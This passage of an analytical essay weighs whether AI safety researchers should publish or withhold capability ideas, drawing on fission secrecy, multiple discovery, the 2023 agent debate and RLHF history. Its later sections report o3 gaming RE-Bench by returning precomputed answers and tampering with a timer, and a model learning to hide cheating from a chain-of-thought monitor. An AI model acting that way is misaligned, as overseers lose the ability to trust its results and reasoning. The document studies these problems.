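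The historian Spencer Weart described what followed in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976). In March, two groups at Columbia University, one led by Szilard and one by Enrico Fermi, found that uranium did release neutrons. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to delay his paper. On 18 March, Joliot-Curie's team published the same finding. Szilard's allies urged the French to withhold their next result. The French replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because American reporters already knew about related work. On 22 April they published an estimate that each split released between three and four neutrons. Within days, physicists in Germany wrote to two government ministries about the possible uses of uranium.

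In the model, *p* and *s* were near their maximum, but *T* was only days. Three groups had the same result at almost the same time, and one of them wouldn't wait. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse with three members, and restraint in New York could not have changed the outcome.

The second attempt was about graphite. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them, and Fermi and Szilard hoped to use graphite because it was cheap. In spring 1940, measurements at Columbia showed that sufficiently pure graphite would probably work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi objected strongly, but gave in when George Pegram, a senior colleague, sided with Szilard.

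Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Heidelberg in early 1941 and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. Impurities in his sample probably misled him. The German programme relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from one plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly attacked. Germany never built a working reactor during the war.

If Bothe had seen Columbia's figure in a journal, he might have suspected that his graphite sample was impure. But historians disagree about how much this would have changed. Mark Walker, who studied the German programme, found that army officials learned that purer graphite might work but judged it too expensive compared with heavy water. The programme was also small and lacked urgent government support. So the silence over graphite may have helped prevent a German reactor, but it wasn't the only obstacle.

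Szilard had a better chance of keeping a result secret in 1940 because war had broken out, which made Fermi easier to persuade, and no rival group was about to publish the same number. The secret was also a measurement. Physicists in several countries had thought of using graphite, but Columbia knew that it worked. Knowledge that an idea works also stayed scarce with chain of thought, and OpenAI revealed the same kind of knowledge with o1.

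When a whole research community stops publishing on a subject, its silence can tip off outsiders that the subject is important. By the summer of 1940, American physicists were sending papers on fission to a committee that could hold them back. Two years later Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. A group of well-known AI researchers might give outsiders the same hint if they all stopped publishing on one subject.

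### How often people make the same discovery

Sociologists have counted simultaneous discoveries for a century. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Robert Merton reported on 264 such cases that he and Elinor Barber had examined. Two people had made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51, and four to nine in the other 34.

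Merton thought duplication was the norm in science. He also thought that lists like these greatly understate it, because scientists who learn that a rival has finished first often drop the project and leave no record. Warren Hagstrom's survey *Competition in Science* (1974) supports him. More than 60 per cent of the about 1,700 American academic scientists surveyed said that someone else had published their result first at least once in their careers.

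Derek de Solla Price modeled such numbers in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) by imagining 1,000 blindfolded men reaching into a tree with 1,000 apples, each grabbing one at random. On average, 368 apples would have no hand on them, 368 would have one, 184 would have two, and 61 would have three. The last two figures are close to Merton's 179 and 51.

In Price's model, 58 per cent of the grabbed apples are held by only one man, so most discoveries have a single discoverer. But 632 of the 1,000 men share an apple and only 368 hold one alone, because each shared apple is held by at least two men. A researcher who has just had an idea is in the position of one of the men, so on Price's assumptions she should put the chance that someone else has it too at 63 per cent.

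Real ideas aren't equally easy to reach, and Price's model doesn't include how long a second discovery takes. In Merton's collection, about a fifth of the duplicates came within a year of each other, and about a third were ten years or more apart. With so much variation, a historical average is a poor guide to *T* for a particular idea.

It is also hard to tell when two discoveries are the same. Thomas Kuhn (1959) studied 12 people who each came close to the principle of energy conservation in the early nineteenth century, and found that they had often been saying different things. Whether two discoveries are the same matters less for a capability idea, because a developer who never learns about the idle components may find another way to save a tenth of the cost. Staying silent then no longer gains any time, even though nobody has rediscovered the trick. *T* should run until developers find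 either the idea or a good substitute.

The researcher can still make a better guess than the average by asking what the idea depended on. If she needed an interpretability tool that came out last month, many other people now have the same tool, so *T* is probably short. If anyone could have had the idea at any time in the past five years and she finds no trace of it, then probably either the idea doesn't work and *p* is low, or few people are looking in the right place and *T* may be several more years.

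### When AI systems search too

All these cases involve people finding ideas at a human pace. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it now had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI labour for every workday of their own. Each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though the company also had more computing power by then.

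People still decided which ideas to pursue. Little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's next report, in November, also showed mixed results. Agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

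Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. On 29 November, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The article uses that term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. The two statements give different impressions, but they are compatible if AI has sped up many steps while others still limit the overall pace.

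The largest estimate is for Anthropic. METR, which had unusual access to the company, judged that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speedup was probably due to AI.

Because AI labour does little to speed up the part of AI progress that comes from using more chips, Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that total progress could double only if methods that get more out of each chip arrived two to three times as fast as before. The training trick would be one of these methods. If every developer searched at that speed, a *T* of 730 days would fall to between 243 and 365, and the 36.5 days in the table to between 12 and 18.

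Cotra also says the fall in *T* might be smaller because new methods need experiments, which need chips, and because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new one takes more work. *T* should fall most for ideas that take little compute to test, such as a prompt, and least for those that need a large training run. None of these reports offers much evidence about MIRI's kind of theory.

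A shorter *T* also doesn't make each day of delay less valuable. Christiano guessed that an extra day would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful, because people would have more realistic systems to study. If that guess is right, halving *T* would leave the value of staying silent about the same.

It has also become harder for outsiders to estimate *p*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A researcher who finds nothing like her trick in the literature can't tell whether Anthropic has already adopted it. If it has, her post won't help the leading company, but it may help the companies behind it catch up. Whether that is harmful depends on whether the leader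 would have used its advantage to go more slowly.

AI may be producing ideas faster than anyone can test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists in many fields, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If the same is true of AI research, an unproven suggestion on a forum competes with more untested ideas than it would have in 2023, and is even less likely to speed up AI. Researchers can prioritize a suggestion that comes with convincing results, so the backlog weakens the case for keeping hunches private more than the case for keeping results private.

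People who use the same few AI models may also get the same ideas from them. OpenAI's case studies of GPT-5 include independent rediscoveries of known scientific results, but OpenAI chose the cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. If a model suggested the training trick to the researcher, it could suggest the same trick to anyone who asked a similar question.

She can check this without telling anybody. She could run a downloadable model on her own computer, so that no company sees her questions. She could then ask it 20 times for ways to make training cheaper, without mentioning what she found. If leaving out idle components comes up in five answers, developers have probably had the same suggestion already. If it never comes up, she has learned less, because the leading companies have stronger models than hers and can ask many more times.

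## The 2023 dispute over discussing language-model agents

Some safety researchers had kept quiet about an idea for making AI more capable, and in spring 2023 other people built it. OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March, and within weeks programmers had written short scripts that let it pursue a goal by itself. The best known was AutoGPT, by Toran Bruce Richards.

A language model on its own responds to a prompt and stops. AutoGPT was a script that ran a language model in a loop, turning the model into a language-model agent. The user typed in a goal, and the script prompted the model to split it into smaller goals. The model worked on one, usually by searching the web or by writing text or code. The script then prompted the model to assess whether the step had succeeded and decide what to do next. Because the model retained nothing between calls, the script saved notes and pasted the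 relevant ones into later prompts. Researchers call the prompts, tools and code around the model "scaffolding".

AutoGPT strayed from its tasks, repeated itself and wrote buggy code, but programs like it were very easy to make. BabyAGI, a similar program, took about three days to make, and GPT-4 wrote all the code. Someone also gave AutoGPT the goal of destroying humanity and named the result ChaosGPT, but it was not capable enough to get very far.

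### What researchers had held back

Seth Herd had spent about 20 years studying how the brain directs its own thinking. He published his first reaction, *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, in April 2023. He called easily made agents "terrible news for capabilities" and wrote that ChaosGPT had given him his first visceral fear of AGI. But he also thought that parts of alignment might be easier than people expected. These agents took their goals and made their plans in English, so anyone could read them.

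On 18 April he followed this with *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, a long post on how agents might improve. He expected better memory and better management of the agent's own thinking to strengthen each other, as they do in people. Some of his suggestions were very simple, such as using a script to ask the model whether its recent steps seemed repetitive, which could stop the agent getting stuck in a loop.

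Herd wrote that he and probably many others had limited their discussion of language-model agents because they considered the idea an infohazard. He now thought it was no longer secret. He had also noticed that not discussing agents had kept him from thinking through what they meant for alignment. Byrnes and Millidge, who disagree about how much secrecy is useful, both commented on his draft.

A cautious researcher has more reason to worry about sharing scaffolding ideas than most other capability ideas. A better memory for agents needs only a few pages of code and paid access to someone else's model, so a reader could have it working the same evening. The training trick with the idle components, by contrast, is little use to anyone who can't afford a large training run.

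The LessWrong user Ozyrus wrote *ICA Simulacra* about a year before publishing it, and kept it private for fear of "burning timelines". The post describes an agent whose prompt combines a fixed identity, a changing account of its surroundings and a list of possible actions. By 2023 other people had proposed, built and tested similar systems, so Ozyrus saw no further risk in posting it. He put the chance that the first weak AGI would have this design above 90 per cent, and he wanted alignment researchers to start studying it immediately.

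His silence probably delayed very little. He thought the language models of the time couldn't run such an agent usefully, so developers would have had to wait for a better model even if they had read his post. Paul Christiano had also publicly described something close to the basic idea in 2015. As with chain of thought, people had the idea long before they could make it work well.

Alignment researchers did lose time. One LessWrong commenter recalled that a few people had foreseen programs like AutoGPT, but many others who worried about alignment were surprised. The commenter feared that secrecy would cause more such surprises, because capability researchers would keep talking to one another. Even so, the commenter thought most policies against sharing dangerous ideas should stay unchanged for now.

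Herd still kept some ideas private. After OpenAI released o1, he wrote that a convincing prediction is also a blueprint, and he offered to explain his ideas about agents' memory only in private messages. But he had come to think that it mattered more for alignment researchers to take short timelines seriously than to hide what they knew. Talented teams were working on the same problems, and he didn't want to assume they were incompetent.

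### Christiano's case for sharing

ARC Evals had to decide how much to publish about its tests of agents, and it asked Christiano for his views. He gave them in July 2023 in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, speaking only for himself. He wanted evaluators to share their tasks, their results and detailed discussion of what agents do well and badly. He also accepted that they would reveal small improvements in agent design when these were hard to separate from the results.

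Part of his case was that agents like AutoGPT are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. At a given level of ability, he argued, people are safer if more of that ability comes from scaffolding and less from a larger model. He gave several reasons:

- An agent of this kind takes steps that a person would approve of, because the model is guessing at each point what a person would do. Nobody has to reward it for reaching some measurable target, so it has less reason to learn reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task.
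- Better scaffolding lets people get the same work out of a weaker model. Christiano thought this made deceptive alignment less likely. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal of its own. He expected the danger to grow with the complexity of the model that developers train as a single unit.
- If the agent divides a large task into parts that people understand, they can see what it is doing and have more places to step in.

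He thought this was also the most plausible route from AI systems weaker than people to stronger ones that people could trust, and that agents could become as useful as humans before any serious reward hacking appeared.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini had made a similar argument that spring in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, and they wanted more support for building such agents. Christiano tentatively guessed that better agents would do more good than harm, but he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding them up as a way of improving safety. Capability researchers were already looking for the same improvements, so a safety researcher who joined them would add little.

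### A day now against half a day later

Christiano also argued that neglecting work on agents could be dangerous. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, a backlog of cheap improvements would build up. Once the commercial rewards grew, developers would make them all in a rush, when the underlying models were much more powerful. He called this backlog "dry tinder", and many people in AI safety call it an overhang.

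On this view, improving agents today uses up a gain that developers would otherwise have made later. Christiano therefore thought that speeding up progress by a day now would slow it by about half a day later (his range was 0 to 0.9 days). Whether the trade is worthwhile also depends on his guess that a later day is worth about twice as much as a day now.

Let *g* be the number of days that people get back later and *v* the value of a later day compared with a day now. The result, measured in today's days, is:

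net gain = *g* × *v* − 1

With his central guesses, this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the trade breaks even. If people get nothing back, they lose a full day. If they get back 0.9 of a day, they gain the equivalent of 0.8 of a day.

| Days given back later (*g*) | A later day is worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
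| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano thought giving up a day now to gain half a day later was "probably" positive, because a later day would often be worth much more than twice as much as a day now. To him, governments seemed to react mainly to what AI could already do. He thought one extra day for policy work in 2023 was far better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

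The column in which all days are worth the same is closest to Soares's model. If safety depends on a long chain of theoretical work, a year in 2023 is worth as much as a year in 2030, and speeding up agents loses time throughout Christiano's range. So the two men can agree about how agents will develop and still disagree about whether improving them is harmful. They differ on whether the most useful safety work is theory that people could already do or experiments that have to wait for stronger systems.

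His estimate of *g* applies only to neglected work. He noted that *g* should average zero across everything that advances AI, because if everything happens a day sooner, powerful AI arrives a day sooner too. He thought *g* was lower in fields that already had a lot of investment, and well below zero for better chips. He also thought the argument was weaker for making language models more efficient than for improving agents. It therefore gives less support for sharing the researcher's training trick, which would not make a model's thinking easier to follow. A reader who reviewed the post later made a similar distinction, classing training techniques for the underlying models as bad to share, and evaluations and scaffolding as fine.

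One commenter noticed a weakness in the dry-tinder argument. People who work on agents now also learn how to build them, so they may be able to put a more powerful model to use as soon as it arrives. Early work on agents would then use up some of the gains available from current models but make it easier to exploit the next one quickly. Another reader pointed out that the argument assumes the next large improvement in AI won't be the fatal one.

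### Who learns from an evaluation

Christiano considered all of this less important than knowing what AI can do. If developers underestimate a model, they may protect it too lightly against theft, or wrongly assume it can't tell a test from real use. Governments may not act until someone shows them a danger is real. He believed realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by "tens of percent".

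He accepted that the same information could speed up AI by attracting investment or by showing researchers what to fix. But people who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do, so a published evaluation mostly informs everyone else. The people pushing hardest on AI were also running short of chips, money and trained staff, so extra enthusiasm would make less difference to them. Since progress depends on so many things, he doubted that any one of them could matter as much as some safety researchers feared. The effects that people blamed on publicity, products and new ideas seemed to him to add up to far more than all the variation in the pace of AI.

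He made a "wild guess" that sharing information about capabilities does five to ten times as much good as harm, even without any special argument about agents. If better understanding cut the risk by 20 per cent, faster progress would cancel only 2 to 4 of those points. He gave no calculation for the ratio and admitted that increases in understanding are hard to measure.

He also thought small groups shouldn't take risks that most of their colleagues would reject, but he believed most AI safety researchers supported sharing such information. He would become more doubtful if he learned that a majority in some relevant community opposed it.

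### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka replied that Christiano was describing a kind of agent that developers were unlikely to build. He wrote that AutoGPT didn't really work, and that he knew of hardly any task on which splitting the work among several model calls beat one well-written prompt. He expected companies to train agents end to end instead, by putting a model in complicated environments, rewarding it for succeeding, and letting it find its own way of planning. He considered this "among the worst ways AI could develop" for anyone trying to align it, because such an agent needn't work in steps that people can follow.

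Someone replied by citing Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Its creators had shown that parts of its scaffolding mattered by removing them one at a time. Habryka thought this was a good example, but he suspected that elaborate scaffolding was mostly the work of people who couldn't train the models themselves. He guessed that OpenAI would tackle the same problem with a lot of reinforcement learning and perhaps a little scaffolding.

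Christiano thought the evidence pointed the other way. He argued that models do much better when they write out their thinking, and that they seem to have learned to do this almost entirely by copying people. He expected growing gaps between a model's immediate answers, its answers after a chain of thought, and its answers when it could also use tools. He guessed that end-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences" to how well agents worked. Habryka predicted that it would make a big difference, and that chains of thought would become a less reliable guide to what a model was doing.

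After this exchange, Christiano revised his post to clarify that he meant knowledge about scaffolding, not about training agents as a single unit. The revised claim is easier to defend but narrower. A researcher who publishes a better way of dividing up tasks can't control whether a company later trains on the resulting agent's successes.

Christiano favoured some reinforcement learning. In his version, an overseer scores each proposed action on whether it looks sensible, perhaps after reading a justification, and the score doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. He thought this was about as safe as training a model to imitate people and more likely to keep up with competitors. Another commenter doubted that it would remove the danger of reward hacking. If one model approves another's actions, and developers select for a high approval rate, the model being judged may learn to fool its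 judge.

Other readers accepted that readable agents were safer but questioned what followed from it:

- If these agents are the easiest route to powerful AI, developers will build them without help. The case for sharing improvements is strongest if some more dangerous route is about equally easy.
- Commercial pressure won't stop at the safe version. Once an agent is good enough to sell, somebody will train it further for results, and the readable structure may disappear.
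- The answer depends on what people would have tried anyway. Testing a ChaosGPT in a controlled setting is plainly useful if someone is about to release one, but building a better ChaosGPT than anyone else would have built is not.

One person who replied was much less sure than Christiano that speeding up agents was harmless, but agreed that people need to know what AI can do, and thought this was enough to justify sharing most evaluation results. Christiano agreed that either reason was sufficient, and he regretted putting the argument about agents first. Habryka also thought that sharing information about capabilities was still good overall.

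### What ARC Evals held back

On 1 August 2023, ARC Evals published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023), which tested whether agents could acquire money and computing power, copy themselves, and adapt to obstacles. The team gave four agents 12 tasks, ranging from looking something up on Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign, with a researcher playing the victim. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

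ARC Evals left out the complete transcripts, the details of its scaffolding, and its fuller account of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. *Managing risks of our own work* explains why. Publishing carried a real risk. Richards had told ARC Evals that a description of its earlier tests, in a document OpenAI released with GPT-4, had inspired him to write AutoGPT. ARC Evals thought someone would soon have made a similar program anyway, since LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, had appeared independently before ARC Evals' work became public.

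ARC Evals mostly agreed with Christiano, though less confidently. Its best guess was that publishing more would reduce risk and that most of the people concerned would approve. But some people who read the draft had serious objections, and there had been little public debate, so it withheld some material. This kept the material from hobbyists, but ARC Evals planned to share some of it with policymakers and with AI companies, which were best able to use it. It would also consider requests from other safety evaluators.

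ARC Evals also reported only how many of the four agents completed each task, not which ones. This made it harder for companies to compete for the best score on a test of dangerous abilities, as a commenter had worried they would.

About a month later, a programmer described in *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* how he built his own agent and got similar results. He estimated that he spent two or three hours improving its prompt, and he skipped the last three tasks because he thought the agent would almost certainly fail them. So the redactions didn't stop an outsider from building a comparable agent. They may still have protected useful information, because the published results he matched were weak, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the unpublished notes would have helped him do better.

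By the following spring, the organisation had become METR and was publishing much of what it had kept back. On 15 March 2024, Barnes, who founded it, and Kinniment announced a public set of resources for testing agents, which included basic agents that anyone could use. In its guidelines for evaluators, METR listed dozens of ways in which agents fail and sorted them by how easily someone could fix them:

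| Kind of failure | Example | How hard it is to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent hands in its answer unchecked, with plenty of its budget left | Easy: show it the remaining budget and remind it to check |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Easy for one task, but the fix may harm performance on others |
| Real | The agent misunderstands a difficult technical idea | No obvious fix |

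A developer could use METR's guidelines as a list of repairs, but METR could hardly run accurate tests without such a list. If an evaluator overlooks an easy fix, the test will make a model look safer than it will be after users have worked on it for a month. METR therefore wanted evaluators to fix the easy failures before scoring a model, and to declare that they knew of no simple way to make it perform dramatically better. The guidelines are a good example of Christiano's earlier point that information about agent design can be hard to separate from evaluation.

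METR went further that November with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, releasing the test environments and records of what the agents had done. It had probably also become less worried about helping developers. The March guidelines already assumed that AI companies had significantly better agents than METR's own.

### How the forecasts turned out

Habryka was right about how companies would train agents. OpenAI trained its deep research agent, released in February 2025, with end-to-end reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks. It also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when and how to use tools, and to train the first model behind its Codex programming agent on real coding tasks. The gains from such training were substantial. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone raised one model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Although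 that model was solving problems rather than acting as an agent, it also had to find its own method.

Christiano was right that chains of thought and tools would become more important. Modern coding agents still use scaffolding, which runs a model in a loop with a command line and a store of notes. But developers now train models to do much of the planning and checking that AutoGPT's script had to prompt the model to do.

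After the first reasoning models appeared, Herd wrote that agents had improved more slowly than he had predicted, and he gave two technical reasons. Models had not learned enough about thinking step by step from ordinary text, because people rarely write down all their steps, so developers had to train this skill specially. Agents had also struggled to read web pages until models could view them as images. Herd still thought language-model agents were likely to be the first dangerous AGI, and he wanted to see more work on aligning them.

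Reward hacking came before human-level usefulness on most long tasks. In June 2025, METR reported that o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at RE-Bench tasks. In one attempt at making a program run faster, o3 found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, and interfered with the timer. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user wanted, it answered no every time. METR estimated at the time that o3 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. OpenAI announced its "automated research intern" more than a year later.

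Two things count in Christiano's favour. The rate of cheating was below 1 per cent on METR's broader set of tasks, where agents usually couldn't see how they would be scored, so whether 2025 brought "serious" reward hacking depends partly on the definition. He had also made his forecast conditional on nobody needing to train agents towards measurable goals. Companies did train agents that way, and the problem he associated with it followed. His account of the danger holds up better than his prediction about what developers would do.

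The evidence on readable reasoning is more mixed. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the host raised with Barnes the worry that a model rewarded only for right answers might write reasoning that helps the model but looks like gobbledygook to people. In an early sign of this, the DeepSeek model trained by reinforcement learning alone mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek then rewarded its successor for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

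Readable reasoning can still be very useful. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a monitor that read a model's chain of thought caught 95 per cent of a certain kind of cheating, while one given only the model's actions caught 60 per cent. The model sometimes wrote that it was going to cheat. But when the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to keep cheating without writing them down. A company that trains its models to have reassuring thoughts may therefore lose its best way of catching them when they cheat.

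A chain of thought can also leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints in questions and measured how often models mentioned the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The models could easily use these hints without writing anything down. A chain of thought is likely to reveal more when the task is hard enough that the model has to work it out in text.

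A later result supports part of Christiano's argument quite directly. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one that thinks briefly, and that monitors can follow the smaller model better, though it costs more to run. This is close to his claim that people are safer when they get a given ability from visible steps instead of a larger model. The finding holds even though developers trained both models with reinforcement learning. But developers have trained later models more intensively, so the reasoning of a late-2026 model may not be as easy to follow. The public often can't check, because companies such as OpenAI show users only a summary of the reasoning.

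It is hard to tell whether there was a rush to pick up neglected improvements to agents. METR found that the length of the tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months in 2024 and early 2025. Such a rush could explain the faster growth, but so could a better training method. Nobody has measured how much faster or slower agents would have improved if people had discussed them more freely in 2023, so the estimate of half a day remains a guess.

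His arithmetic now gives a different answer. Agents have become one of the main things AI companies spend money on, so by his reasoning *g* should have fallen. If it is now 0.1 and later days are still worth twice as much, speeding up agents by a day loses the equivalent of 0.8 of a day. The loss may be more serious, because the day would come out of the period when AI systems are already powerful, which is the time he most wanted to save.

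## Has published safety research sped up AI?

Keeping safety research private delays AI only if publishing it would have sped AI up. People most often cite two published results as evidence that safety research has sped up AI. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that helped turn a language model into ChatGPT. The other is Anthropic's study of induction heads, which engineers have used in designing cheaper kinds of language model.

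### How RLHF led to ChatGPT

A language model that has only learned to predict text may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. To correct this with RLHF, developers have the model write several answers to a request and ask people which they prefer. They train a second model to predict those preferences, then reward the language model for answers the second model scores highly.

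Paul Christiano worked on the method as alignment research. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train a system on people's judgements of its actions. He wrote about the idea in 2015 and began working on it full time at OpenAI in 2017. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real human ratings instead of simulated ones. Geoffrey Irving then built a team that applied the method to language models and finished its first project in 2019. Other staff later used the method in products, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

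Two months later, Christiano (2023) defended this work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He had never expected RLHF to be enough for very powerful systems, since people can't always tell that an action is harmful. But he thought it would be hard to study RLHF's flaws, or interest anyone in fixing them, before somebody had built it. He had hoped to move on quickly to more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. In the comments he admitted that these methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Safety research therefore gained less from the early start than he had hoped.

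Christiano also doubted that RLHF had sped up AI much. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to make AI more capable, so he expected their accidental contributions to be small. Developers could have got much of the same benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and he thought someone else would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He also disliked the idea of delaying AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want, which he compared to opposing a better tax code in the hope that painful taxes would turn the public against new ones.

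In a footnote he added later, he made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent in those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

### The dispute over ChatGPT

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka argued that the effect was much larger. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano at first called this unreasonable, but he could accept it once he learned how broadly Habryka was defining investment. Habryka put the total for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2 to 5 per cent.

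They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive. Christiano thought it would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected each dollar of the new money to speed up AGI three to five times as much as a dollar of other AI spending. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would be at least four to eight weeks. At the 2 per cent chance per year used earlier for Soares's model, that is about 0.15 to 0.3 percentage points, compared with about 0.02 for Christiano's few days.

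Comparing two of OpenAI's earlier models gives a rough idea of how much RLHF contributed. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that people had rated highest, and used full RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. One commenter found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation than text-davinci-002, while another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003 and more annoying. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two earlier models, so any improvement may not be due to RLHF alone. The older model had also learned from human ratings, so the comparison can't show how well developers would have done without them.

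Habryka saw further evidence in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for its hostility to users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka considered the result commercially useless. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. One commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent bad ones, which large companies worry about before they release a product. If so, RLHF was useful to businesses for much the same reason it was useful for safety.

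Even Habryka's estimate doesn't measure the harm done by publishing, because OpenAI both developed RLHF and released ChatGPT. If Christiano and his colleagues had never published a paper about RLHF, OpenAI could still have used it, and only its competitors would have had to wait. To keep RLHF out of ChatGPT, the researchers would have had to avoid the work or do it elsewhere. Christiano thought the strongest case against people like him was that they had helped to train language models at all.

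These estimates also leave out RLHF's possible contribution to later reasoning models. OpenAI and DeepSeek trained those models with reinforcement learning, and by then people who worked on RLHF had spent years learning how to apply reinforcement learning to language models. Nobody seems to have estimated how much this experience helped.

### What engineers took from the study of induction heads

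If a story mentions "Dr Okafor" and "Dr" appears again later, an induction head in a language model finds what followed "Dr" the first time and predicts "Okafor". Anthropic's paper *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) gave evidence that these heads might account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. It presented this kind of reverse engineering as a possible way to make AI safer.

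Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues used the finding in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) to improve state-space models, which compete with the transformer, the design behind most large language models. A transformer's attention layers compare each word with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. State-space models instead keep a running summary of fixed size, so they need much less computation on long texts, but they were worse at language.

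To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small models a test based on induction heads, in which a model had to recall the symbol that followed a marker earlier in a sequence. In a related test, associative recall, it had to remember several pairs of symbols. Existing state-space models did poorly, so Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, to pass these tests. They then trained larger models on real text and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

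| Design | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, an earlier state-space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another earlier one | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

H3 nearly matched the transformer, so this is a case of engineers using published safety research to build a better model. But the table gives two reasons to be cautious about how much the research helped. Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tests but slightly better on real text, so the tests are an imperfect guide to how well a model handles it. And once the models had two ordinary attention layers, H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces almost disappeared.

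Fu and colleagues took their target from Anthropic's paper but worked out for themselves how to reach it. Researchers had used associative recall as a test before 2022, so Fu and colleagues might well have found the same weakness without the paper.

Gu and Dao (2023) took the design further in *Mamba* by making what the model kept in its summary depend on what it was reading. They again used the induction test to explain why this was necessary. Their model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) matched transformers twice its size, and the design generated text five times as fast as a transformer of similar size. That month, the Stanford group behind H3 argued in *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (Hazy Research, 2023) that simple tests were critical for measuring the efficiency of such designs. The group had spent weeks refining its own version of one such test, associative recall.

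Several companies now use layers of this general kind. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01, Nemotron-H, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear as examples. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-H has 24 layers of Mamba's successor and only four attention layers. For every full attention layer, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three layers that need less compute.

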